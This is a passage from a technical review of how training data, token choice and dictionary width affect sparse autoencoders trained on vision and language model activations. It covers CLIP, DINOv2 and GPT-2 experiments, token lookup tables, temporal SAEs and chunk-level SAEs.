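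Loss can also fall without any improvement in the model's answers. Suppose a classifier gives the right class a probability of 99% on nine images out of ten and 1% on the tenth. Its average loss is

$$0.9 \times (-\ln 0.99) + 0.1 \times (-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.47$$

If a blurrier activation makes the classifier less confident, so that the probabilities become 95% and 5%, the loss drops to about 0.35 even though the classifier still gets nine images out of ten right. Accuracy figures would show whether this happened to CLIP, but Fry reported only the loss. The accuracy figures from Rao and colleagues show no improvement.

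Testing Fry's SAE on captioned web images would help decide between the explanations. If the SAE keeps only information useful for ImageNet, CLIP's loss should rise on those images. If it removes general noise, the loss should fall there too.

### Everyday scenes and birds

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of image datasets in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with the same range of settings on COCO, which has photographs of everyday scenes, and on CUB, which has only birds. COCO is labelled for 80 kinds of object, and CUB for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or throat colour.

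Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2 for up to 50 epochs, at six widths from 128 to 4,096 latents. On COCO, wider SAEs always reconstructed the test images better. On CUB, a dataset of bird images, the error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose as they got wider. They attributed this to overfitting, because the dictionaries were too large for the complexity of the dataset.

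This appears to support the dataset explanation, since a wide SAE seems to run out of things to learn from the narrow dataset, but CUB is also much smaller than COCO. Its standard training set has 5,994 images, while COCO's has 82,783 or 118,287, depending on the edition. With 32 latents active on each image, an SAE with 4,096 latents gets an average of 47 training images per latent on CUB and at least 647 on COCO. An SAE would likely overfit with only 47 images per latent, each shown up to 50 times, however complex the birds are. The training method also plays a part, because Klotz and colleagues report no such rise for the TopK SAEs, which were trained on the same images.

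To separate variety from quantity, they would have needed a third set of SAEs, trained on 5,994 images from COCO.

They also measured how well the latents correspond to the labelled concepts. For each concept, they looked for up to three latents that together were active on the images with that label and inactive on the others. They then subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same width, because a larger dictionary has more latents that match a label by chance. With CLIP, the BatchTopK SAEs for birds scored best at 512 latents and the Matryoshka ones at 256, and both scored worse at larger widths. On COCO, the scores for both types held steady or kept rising as width increased.

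A second test checked whether those latents respond to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain or spotted breast, or a street with and without an umbrella. The latents matched to the concept should switch on when it is present and off when it is absent.

| CLIP, larger dictionaries | Birds (CUB) | Everyday scenes (COCO) |
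|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | worse | worse beyond about 1,000 latents |
| TopK | much worse | worse beyond about 1,000 latents |
| JumpReLU | roughly stable | slightly worse at 4,096 latents |
| Matryoshka | worse | best at 2,048 latents, then level |

On this test, three of the four types got worse as their dictionaries got wider, even on the varied dataset, so a shortage of concepts can't be the only reason wide dictionaries do badly. The declines on COCO were mild in DINOv2, which suggests that the vision model matters as well as the images.

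A narrow dataset can still be hard for an SAE to learn from. CUB contains only birds, but some of their features are common and others are rare, and an SAE learns the common ones first. When Klotz and colleagues looked for latents for purple underparts, none of the four most activating images showed the feature. Very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and the researchers concluded that the SAE had too few examples to learn the concept. For cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts, all four images showed the feature.

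### How the choice of text affects the autoencoder

Researchers can vary an SAE's training text while keeping everything else fixed, but nobody has properly done the equivalent with large image datasets. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much variance each SAE explained on each kind of text.

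| | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Trained on the Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did 6 or 7 points worse than the other on the other's training text, even though it used more active latents there. An SAE trained on ImageNet has the same advantage when tested on ImageNet, so its explained variance there would probably overstate how much of CLIP's activations it can reconstruct on other images.

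When each SAE was tested on the kind of text it was trained on, the two scored almost the same. If narrower text were much easier to learn, the SAE trained on conversations should have scored clearly higher. This agrees with Koriagin and colleagues' finding for Python code, though neither the conversations nor the code was balanced the way ImageNet is.

Inserting the SAEs also raised the language model's loss in all four combinations, by 0.28 and 0.39 on the kind of text each SAE was trained on and by 0.50 and 0.62 on the other kind. So training and testing on the same narrow data isn't enough to produce the improvement Fry saw. Fry's test was easier in one respect, because he replaced only the class token and left the patch tokens unchanged.

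The kind of training data can matter more than the amount. Kissane and colleagues studied the direction in which the model's activations for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones. A single latent from the conversation SAE reconstructed this direction better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. An SAE they trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the Pile SAE, which was trained on 400 million.

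Kissane and colleagues' explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents gains little by using one to represent them. Templeton and colleagues found the same relation between frequency and width. It suggests that a vision SAE could need few images for concepts that are common in its dataset and very many for the rest. But Kissane and colleagues chose a concept that is obviously more common in conversations, and they trained only one SAE on each dataset.

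Better reconstruction on a narrow subject doesn't always come from new latents. Jacob Drori, whose work Kissane and colleagues discuss, adapted SAEs for the language model Gemma 2B to school and college textbooks, using 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. When he continued training a general SAE on physics textbooks, it reconstructed physics better, but its latents hardly changed and kept their old interpretations. He also trained a small extra SAE on only the part of each activation that the general one had failed to reconstruct. This helped the model's predictions slightly less than continued training did, but the extra SAE's latents activated less often on ordinary web text. In a blind comparison, raters judged its latents more specific to mathematics than those of a small SAE trained directly on mathematics textbooks. A few million tokens were therefore enough to find some specialised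 latents once another SAE had captured the common features.

The choice of text also affects whether two SAEs find the same latents. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed, using 100 million tokens for most models. They suspected that SAEs become unreliable when the text is unlike anything the language model has learned, so they compared existing datasets with text the model had generated from an empty prompt.

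Training on unfamiliar text lowered the agreement between two SAEs in some cases, but not reliably. For Pythia 2.8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text and between 13% and 22% when trained on three collections of instructions. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the SAEs shared 71% on the model's own text, about the same on two of the instruction sets, and 61% on the third.

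In all five models that Cho and colleagues tested, however, at least one of two large collections of general web text gave more agreement than text the model generated itself. They think web text is varied enough to cover what the models have learned, while the generated text began with too narrow a range of first words. If variety made an SAE's task harder, the web collections should have given less agreement.

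Agreement varied little between these texts, however, and far more between models. On GPT-2, it ranged from 52% to 54% across the web collections and the generated text, and on Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 9% to 11%. Some of the gap between models comes from differences in the SAEs' settings, and the Llama SAEs trained on 150 million tokens instead of 100 million.

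## One activation per image or one per patch

Choosing between class tokens and patch tokens affects both how much data an SAE gets and what it can learn. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on class tokens and another on patch tokens from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The class-token SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on two million presentations, while the patch SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on up to 100 million. On ImageNet, two million class tokens take about one and a half passes through the images, but 100 million patches take less than a third of one pass.

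The two SAEs also learn different things. An SAE trained on class tokens can only learn what the model has passed on to its summary of the image. Gu and colleagues traced individual class-token latents back to the patches by calculating which patch latents most affected them. When they shifted the patch activations along a combination of those latents' directions, the class-token latent responded consistently, even though the patch latents in the combination could represent different visual patterns. An SAE trained only on class tokens therefore captures the combined effect but not the separate patch latents behind it.

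Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, compared SAEs on different token positions in DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images into 1,000 classes. The SAEs had 24,576 latents, with 128 active on average. An SAE on the last layer's class token explained 99.3% of the variance, compared with 94.7% on patches, but 86% of its latents were dead. An SAE trained on all positions had 37% dead latents.

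Too little data is an obvious possible cause, since a class-token run gets one activation from an image that could supply 197. But the model seems to matter too, judging by Zhang's other SAEs. After DeiT-III was trained further on the same task, the share of dead features on its class token fell to 76%. It was 68% in a version that also had 70% of its weights pruned. Zhang used the same images and SAE settings each time, so the number of images can't explain these differences. A network trained only to sort images into 1,000 classes may not encode much besides the class in its final class token.

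### How many independent examples an image gives

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. The second interview adds less than the first, because people who live together resemble each other. Suppose we want to know how often a feature is active, and we take $m$ positions from each image. If any two positions in the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

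$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent positions. With 257 positions and an assumed correlation of 0.1, that is $257 / (1 + 25.6)$, or about 9.7. The same formula applies to tokens from one document.

| Assumed correlation | Image with 257 positions | Document with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 257 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 72 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

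An image is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent positions, no matter how many positions it contains. At a correlation of 0.1, a million images and a million documents would be equivalent to nearly the same number of independent positions, although the documents contain almost four times as many activations.

The correlation differs from feature to feature. A latent for "photographed at night" that is active on every patch of a night scene has a correlation close to 1, so the other 256 positions add almost nothing. A latent for an edge at a particular angle may be active on only a few scattered patches, so most positions provide new information about it. Training on patches therefore multiplies the data for local patterns much more than for features of the whole image. The formula is a simplification, because neighbouring patches resemble each other more than distant ones do, and because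 an SAE has to learn a feature's direction as well as its frequency.

Researchers have measured how similar patches are, but not in a way that gives us $\rho$. *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021) reports that the average cosine similarity between patches of the same image rises with depth and passes 0.7 after the last layer of a 24-layer model. Much of that similarity could come from a direction that activations from all images share. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but point in opposite directions once we subtract their average, $(10, 0)$.

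*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting each image's average before comparing its patches. But this also removes what the patches of that image have in common, which the sample-size formula depends on. A better measurement would subtract the average over all images, then compare pairs of patches from the same image with pairs from different images.

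For text, the evidence of correlation is more direct. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), once a latent had activated, the signal along its direction faded more slowly over the following tokens in natural documents than in shuffled ones. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the usual SAE objective treats every token as independent of the ones before it. Text SAEs nevertheless use all the tokens because, according to *DLM-Scope*, taking every position makes better use of each passage than taking just one.

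Gu and colleagues shuffled their patch activations before training to reduce the effect of these correlations. Shuffling helps because each batch then contains patches from many images instead of a few, but it doesn't add any information or increase the number of images in the dataset.

### A suite trained on 1.2 billion activations

*CLIP ViT L scope*, by Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal, used more distinct activations than any other image run described so far. It trained eight SAEs, each on a different layer of a CLIP model. The activations came from all 257 positions in 4.5 million LAION images, which gives about 1.2 billion. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, the same number as Fry's, with 32 active at a time.

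| Training data per latent | Fry's SAE | Each SAE in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 20 | 18,000 |
| Images | 20 | 69 |

The suite used about 900 times as many activations as Fry did, but only three and a half times as many images.

Almost none of the latents were dead. At layer 20, only five of the 65,536 had not fired in the last ten million activations. Explained variance ranged from 64% to 76%, lower than the 86% that Fry reported. But Fry's SAE only had to reconstruct class tokens, which were also easier to reconstruct in DeiT-III, and ImageNet is less varied than LAION.

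To test how readable the latents were, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal showed GPT-4o two grids, each with the nine images that most activated one latent on the class token, and asked which latent another image belonged to. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time at layer 11, 91% at layer 20 and 86% at layer 22, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is easier than describing a latent precisely, because the two latents in a pair usually stand for unrelated things.

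Throughout training, the SAEs reconstructed patches near the edge of the image better than those in the middle. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal presume that the middle of a photograph contains more information because the main subject tends to be there. The edges may also be more alike from one photograph to the next, so that an SAE would train on more examples of each edge pattern and learn them better. Moving the subject to the side of the picture would help show whether the difference comes from a patch's contents or its position.

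*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the suite, calls its analysis preliminary and states that it has not shown anything rigorously. It also doesn't show that 1.2 billion activations were necessary, because it includes no comparison with a smaller run. However, copies of each SAE were saved roughly every 100 million activations, and anyone could use them to check when the latents stopped changing, although later copies differ from earlier ones in training time as well as in the number of images.

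### Why patches might need more active latents

*Prisma* reports that its SAEs for CLIP have more than 500 active latents per patch, while SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 have 12 to 74 per token. In a related paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give similar figures of 300 to 700 per patch and 20 to 50 per token. They suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways.

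One possible explanation is that a patch contains more information than a token. A 32-pixel square has 3,072 colour values, whereas a token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Joseph and colleagues found more active latents on patches in the middle of the image, which fits this explanation. The reconstruction errors in the larger suite also fit, because the number of active latents was fixed at 32 and extra complexity in a patch could only show up as a larger error. If information per patch is the cause, a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches should need fewer active latents per patch than one with 32-pixel patches. None of these papers makes that comparison.

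Another is that the sparsity penalty was too weak. Joseph and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the outputs of CLIP's MLP blocks with a range of penalties, and the number of active latents changed enormously:

| CLIP layer | Per position, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | Class token, $\lambda = 0.0001$ | Per position, $\lambda = 0.00001$ | Class token, $\lambda = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3 | 598 | 36 |
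| 1 | 250 | 4 | 1,479 | 89 |
| 3 | 417 | 7 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

The weaker penalty improved reconstruction, raising explained variance at layer 5 from 77% to 98%. But we can't tell from the table how many latents CLIP itself needs. Using the same $\lambda$ for CLIP and GPT-2 wouldn't make the comparison fair either. If one model's activations are ten times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 but the penalty only by a factor of ten, so the same $\lambda$ has a tenth of the influence.

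Comparing reconstructions at a fixed number of active latents is more informative. Koriagin and colleagues' text SAE, with 64,000 latents, 32 of them active, explained 70% of the variance in Llama's activations after 1.28 billion presentations. The CLIP suite, with the same number of active latents and almost the same width and number of presentations, explained 64% to 76%. The models are very different and the suite calculates explained variance slightly differently, so a gap of a few points would not be meaningful. But if patches needed ten times as many latents as tokens, the CLIP scores should be much lower than the Llama score. Part of the contrast in *Prisma* may come from using GPT-2, a small and old model, to represent language.

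Joseph and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on CLIP with 64 active latents, which explained between 68% and 83% of the variance. In their evaluation, replacing CLIP's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions didn't reduce its performance at any layer. But the test was probably faulty, so this isn't strong evidence that 64 latents are enough. Before they inserted any SAE, CLIP's loss was 6.762, barely better than the $\ln 1000 = 6.908$ it would get by guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. With a starting loss that close to guessing, the test can't show how much a reconstruction destroys. In the same paper's evaluation of the ReLU SAEs, CLIP's loss was about 3.41.

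The counts of active latents for CLIP ViT-B/32 and GPT-2 are both per position, so units don't explain the difference between them. CLIP has 500 active latents at each of 50 positions, or 25,000 per image, while GPT-2 has 12 to 74 at each token. Dividing CLIP's 500 by 50 would give 10, which is below GPT-2's range. But the same division for a 50-token passage would reduce GPT-2's range to 0.24 to 1.5, so the ratio between the two models would stay the same.

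A count of different latents per image would be more useful. Joseph and colleagues report a total per image, but it reaches 94,364 in an SAE with only 49,152 latents, so it must include a latent once for every patch on which it is active. With 500 active latents at each of 50 positions, an image could use anything from 500 different latents, if every position shared the same ones, to 25,000, if no positions shared any. A 50-token passage with 74 active latents per token could use anything from 74 to 3,700. These ranges overlap, so an image and a short passage may use similar numbers of different latents.

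A few unusual patches could also raise the average, but they can't account for a factor of ten. Vision transformers tend to produce a few patch tokens with very large activations, and Joseph and colleagues attribute much of the variation between patches to them. Some newer models have extra positions, called register tokens, that take over this role. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on such tokens from a small DINOv2 model. The latents of these SAEs were active only slightly more often than those of SAEs trained on all tokens, and such tokens are a small share of the total.

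### How the class token fills up with depth

The class token gets all its information about an image from the patches through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. *Prisma* reports that live latents in CLIP shift from the patches to the class token with depth. This makes sense because CLIP's training loss depends only on the final class token. By the last layers, information in a patch is useful only if attention has yet to move it to the class token.

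Two other experiments show how quickly the class token accumulates features. Zhang trained a separate SAE on the class token at each of five layers of DeiT-III and counted live latents. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained on all positions, then counted the latents active on the class tokens of at least 10 of 500,000 images.

| Depth in the model | DeiT-III, 12 layers | CLIP, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
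| Early | 0.07% (layer 3) | 0.1% (layer 2) |
| Before the middle | 0.15% (layer 5) | 1.1% (layer 8) |
| After the middle | 0.79% (layer 7) | 7.9% (layer 14) |
| Late | 11.3% (layer 9) | 20.4% (layer 20) |
| Near the end | 14.1% (layer 11) | 15.9% (layer 22) |

At layer 3 of DeiT-III, only about 17 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were live. On average, 16 of them were active on each image, and together the live latents explained 99.98% of the variance. As with the early class-token SAE in *Prisma*, activations at this layer vary so little that the SAE would learn little more from another million images.

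The share of latents active on patches doesn't seem to fall as far as the share active on the class token. At every layer in the CLIP suite, fewer than 0.1% of latents were dead, even where a fifth or less responded to the class token, so almost all the others must have been active on patches.

DINOv2 has the same nearly empty early class token, although it learned without captions or labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained class-token SAEs on all 40 of its layers, using 1.2 million ImageNet images for three epochs. They found little latent activity in the early layers. In their supplement, they conclude that the early class token contains no information, but an SAE can't establish that. If the class token varies only slightly between images, the sparsity penalty for using a latent outweighs the reconstruction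 error from ignoring the variation, even if a later layer amplifies that variation. They could test this by training a classifier directly on the early class tokens.

Depth therefore has a large effect on what a sparse autoencoder can learn from a million images. Fry's choice of the class token at layer 22 was close to the best available, since many latents are active there and they were readable in the test with GPT-4o. The same training on the same images at layer 2 would probably have given him a few dozen latents that were active on almost every image.

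### What denser codes would mean for data

If patches do need more active latents than tokens, each latent gets more examples from the same number of activations. With 49,152 latents and a million activations, each latent gets about 1,000 examples at an L0 of 50 and about 10,000 at an L0 of 500. By this count, the vision SAE would need a tenth as much data.

But each example is also harder to learn from. With an L0 of 500 instead of 50, the SAE has to separate each active latent's contribution from those of 499 others instead of 49, within an activation of only 768 numbers, and many different combinations could fit almost equally well. The experiments on random seeds suggest that this is a serious problem. In both Li's vision SAEs and Lim and colleagues' text SAEs, agreement between runs was far lower when many latents were active, although Li's settings also differed in other ways. An SAE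 with many active latents might reconstruct well after relatively little data but need far more before separate runs find the same latents, if they ever do.

None of these experiments shows which effect is larger, or how much an additional patch helps compared with an additional image. One way to find out would be to train two SAEs on ten million patch activations each, with the same vision model, width and L0. The first would use one patch from each of ten million images, and the second would use every patch from about 39,000 images. If both SAEs found the same latents, the number of activations would be a reasonable measure of the data. If the second lacked many of the first one's latents, the number of images would be the better measure, and the suite's 1.2 billion activations would be closer in size to Fry's million than they appear.

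## Surface patterns and abstract concepts in text autoencoders

LawrenceC's other suggestion was that vision models represent abstract concepts more prominently because images offer fewer simple shortcuts than text. To explain why text SAEs would need more data, the argument has to go through five steps:

1. Short word sequences predict much of the next token.
2. Language models therefore represent those sequences strongly.
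3. An SAE rewarded for reconstruction spends many of its latents on them.
4. The SAE has to be wider to represent abstract concepts as well.
5. The wider SAE needs more data before it learns those concepts.

There is good evidence that short sequences are predictive, that language models represent them strongly and that SAEs use latents for them. The evidence about width is indirect and partly contradicts the argument. Wider SAEs need more data to reconstruct activations well, but nobody has tested whether surface patterns increase the amount needed for abstract concepts.

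### How well short sequences predict text

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) built prediction rules by counting short sequences in a language model's training text. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. After "the old boat", one rule uses the counts of what follows those exact words, while another uses the counts of what follows "the", any word, and "boat". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule's most likely next token matched the model's 79% of the time for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia.

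These percentages overstate what the rules could do alone, because Nguyen chose among up to 378 of them after seeing the model's prediction. He says the result describes the model's behaviour but does not explain it.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested three simple predictors of the probability a model gives a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. Together they explained up to 98% of the variance, the highest figure across more than 1,400 model checkpoints, some from very early in training. The third predictor, closeness of meaning, isn't a surface pattern. They also found that models rely less on the shortest word sequences as training continues, and that larger models move further away from them. Arguments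 based on surface patterns may therefore be weaker for large models than for the small ones used in many SAE experiments.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to make a prediction. They took tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, hid all but the last 32 tokens of context, and restored more until the model confidently made the same prediction. In long documents, 75% to 80% of these predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

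But even 32 tokens are about 24 English words, enough to show that a passage is about a wedding. Nearby text can be enough because it reveals the subject, so the result doesn't show that the model used surface patterns. Leaving out wrong and uncertain predictions may also have removed many of the cases that need more context.

### How much of an activation comes from its last token

A pattern can be useful for prediction without taking up much of an activation. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured more directly how much of an activation comes from the token itself in *Tokenized SAEs*. They gave the language model each token in its vocabulary with no other text, then compared the resulting activations with those at the end of 38,000 ordinary passages. If context dominated, the activation for "bank" at the end of a paragraph about rivers would look little like the activation for "bank" alone.

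More than 20% of the time, the activation at the end of a passage was closer to the activation of the passage's last token on its own than to that of any other single token. Tokens that differed only in capitals or spaces counted as the same. This held across the models and layers tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A token picked at random would almost never match the last token. In many other cases, the last token was among the closest.

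Dooms and Wilhelm also found that cutting a passage to its last three tokens barely changed the direction of GPT-2's activations. This is weaker evidence than the ranking, because activations can look similar just by sharing a common direction, as image patches do. A shared direction affects the ranking less because it raises the similarity to every token.

The part of an activation that comes from context may still matter a great deal to the model, but an SAE is trained to reduce squared error. Suppose the part due to the last token has length 9, the part due to the topic has length 3, and the two are at right angles. Leaving out the token part adds 81 to the squared error, compared with 9 for the topic part. An SAE with too few latents for both will therefore prioritize the token, even if the topic interests researchers more.

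### Latents for single words

Dooms and Wilhelm found that some short sequences in a collection of web text were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. In a widely used public SAE for GPT-2 small, they found that common tokens had lower reconstruction error than rare ones and activated fewer latents. Error also fell as frequency rose among the 92,000 most common token pairs, though less steeply. This is what one would expect if the most common tokens have their own latents while rarer ones share latents with similar words.

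At layer 8 of GPT-2, 76% of the SAE's latents responded to at least one token given alone. Not all of these are surface features, since a latent for musical instruments should respond to "accordion" alone, as well as to "violin" and "drum". Some of the other 24% respond to short sequences. Only a minority of the latents at this layer responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found that these had more interesting meanings. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

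Other SAEs show the same tendency. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of latents in a public SAE that respond to the word "the". Even latents that researchers have picked out as signs of reasoning often depend on a few words. Across the models and datasets in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), 30% to 78% of the top-ranked candidates had more than half their total activation on just 30 tokens.

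A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different widths on the same layer of GPT-2, each latent in the wider SAEs responded strongly to fewer tokens. The narrowest SAEs had too few latents to dedicate any to individual words, while the widest had many latents for specific words. Some of the added latents evidently divide surface patterns more finely. The comparison measured only how specific latents were to particular tokens, so the wider SAEs may still have had more abstract latents in total.

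### A lookup table for tokens

If part of an activation depends only on the last token, an SAE doesn't need latents to reconstruct that part. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the entry for the current token, $t$, to the usual reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}} + T_t$$

For example, suppose the activation is $(4, 1)$ and the table's entry for the token is $(4, 0)$. The latents then have to reconstruct only $(0, 1)$, the part that depends on context. The encoder still receives the whole activation, so the table doesn't change what the latents can detect.

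Each entry starts as half the activation the language model computes for its token alone, so the table is useful before training begins. Training then adjusts the entries along with the rest of the SAE. An entry changes only when its token appears, so Dooms and Wilhelm gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the SAE's.

They trained TopK SAEs with and without the table on layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small, using about 250 million tokens for each. The SAEs with the table matched the ordinary ones' final reconstruction error and effect on GPT-2's predictions after roughly 25 to 42 million tokens, six to ten times fewer. Looking up the entries added only 3% to 5% to the training time.

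The table also helped on Pythia-1.4B, a model about ten times larger. At layer 12, inserting the ordinary SAE raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the one with a table. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. These SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, but the gap showed no sign of narrowing.

Part of this advantage comes from a larger dictionary. The table for GPT-2 has about 50,000 vectors, while the SAE has 12,288 latents, and the table entry in use doesn't count as an active latent. Training is also faster partly because the table starts with values taken from the language model, which requires only one activation per token in the vocabulary.

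The latents changed too. With the table, fewer than 5% responded to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning:

| Average complexity | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| TopK SAE | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Public SAE | 2.5 | |

They describe these ratings as preliminary because the sample is small. The public SAE scored close to the others without a table, so the differences may be partly due to how the two ordinary SAEs were trained.

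Removing single tokens also leaves many other surface patterns. Of the first 25 latents in the TopK SAE with a table, only one had an overall theme, the plots of films. Most of the others responded to parts of words or short sequences, such as "shown that" or a number followed by "feet". Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences, but the number of possible entries grows very quickly with length.

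### Features that last longer than a word

Bhalla and colleagues took a different approach, based on how quickly features change. In a recipe, the topic of cooking lasts for the whole passage, while a feature for plural nouns switches on and off from word to word. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its latents for slowly changing features. These latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can, and the other 80% help reconstruct what they miss.

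An extra loss encourages the slow latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. For a token at position $t$, one half of this loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

Here $z_t$ contains the activations of the slow latents, $s$ is cosine similarity, and the sum covers the previous token of every example in the batch, including the correct one. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of the two tokens. Suppose a batch has three examples, and $z_t$ has a similarity of 0.8 to its own previous token and 0.1 to the other two. The loss is about 0.69. If all three similarities were 0.1, it would be about 1.10. The comparison with other examples stops the SAE from simply giving every token in every passage the same slow latents.

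Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, then used small groups of latents to identify each token's part of speech, the exam question it came from, and that question's subject. Temporal SAEs were clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at identifying the question and its subject, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

This change barely affected the usual scores. On Gemma, all three types scored 0.83 on automated interpretability and explained 75% or 76% of the variance. Two SAEs can therefore score equally well on these tests but differ in how well they represent what a passage is about.

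### Encoding whole passages

*Beyond Token Scale* tests whether an SAE learns more abstract features when it no longer has to reconstruct individual tokens. All of its SAEs are trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized language model, using one billion tokens. Each SAE has 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time. The text comes in pairs of neighbouring chunks from the same document. Each chunk has 32 to 512 tokens, and the model reads the two chunks separately.

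Two of the SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, encode one token at a time. The other three average the activations over a chunk before encoding them. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk uses it to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both. Predicting the neighbouring chunk's average should favour information that the two chunks share even when their wording differs.

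The researchers then tested 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. For each latent, a language model examined ten passages from different documents on which the latent was strongly active. The model was not told which SAE the latent came from. A latent passed if a single concept explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule could account for the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and local grammar.

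Under these rules, a latent that responds only to the word "France" would fail, while one that also responds to Parisian cafés and the Tour de France could pass. Latents with no consistent pattern also fail, so not every latent that fails is a surface feature.

| SAE | What it encodes | What it predicts | Share of latents that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | one token | the same token | 17.2% |
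| Temporal | one token | the same token | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | average of a chunk | the same average | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | average of a chunk | the same average and its neighbour's | 29.5% to 34.4% |

With 1,000 latents per SAE, the sampling error is only two or three percentage points, which is too small to explain why Mean-Chunk's share is twice BatchTopK's. But the census depends on one language model's judgement of what counts as a surface rule.

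Averaging probably produces most of the gain. A word that appears once in a 200-token chunk contributes only half a percent of the average, while a topic that affects every token keeps its full strength. None of the three Joint-Chunk settings exceeded Mean-Chunk's share, so predicting the neighbour seems to add little on this measure. Because the language model and the text were the same throughout, the comparison is good evidence that reconstructing single tokens pushes an SAE towards surface features.

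The Temporal SAE result and Bhalla and colleagues' finding appear to conflict because the two tests measure different things. A few good topic latents can make a passage's subject easy to identify without changing the census much. Only a fifth of a Temporal SAE's latents have to change slowly, so doubling the share of abstract features among them would raise the overall share by about 3.4 percentage points, which is roughly the sampling error in a comparison of two SAEs.

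Two further tests in *Beyond Token Scale* support the census, though both favour the chunk-level SAEs. In one, the researchers looked for latents that detect backtracking, where someone changes a plan after hitting an obstacle. When they rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait", the Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of them, while the BatchTopK and Temporal latents each detected under 5%. However, the rewriting deliberately removed words that had activated the token-level SAEs, which made the test harder for them than for Mean-Chunk.

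The other test was to match a passage with another from the same document, out of 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. The test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, which also links passages from the same document.

Averaging over a chunk hides which word activated a latent. The census also doesn't prove that the BatchTopK SAE lacked the concepts that Mean-Chunk found. If 17.2% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents are abstract, it has about 11,000 abstract latents, and nobody compared them with Mean-Chunk's.

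### Models that have learned nothing

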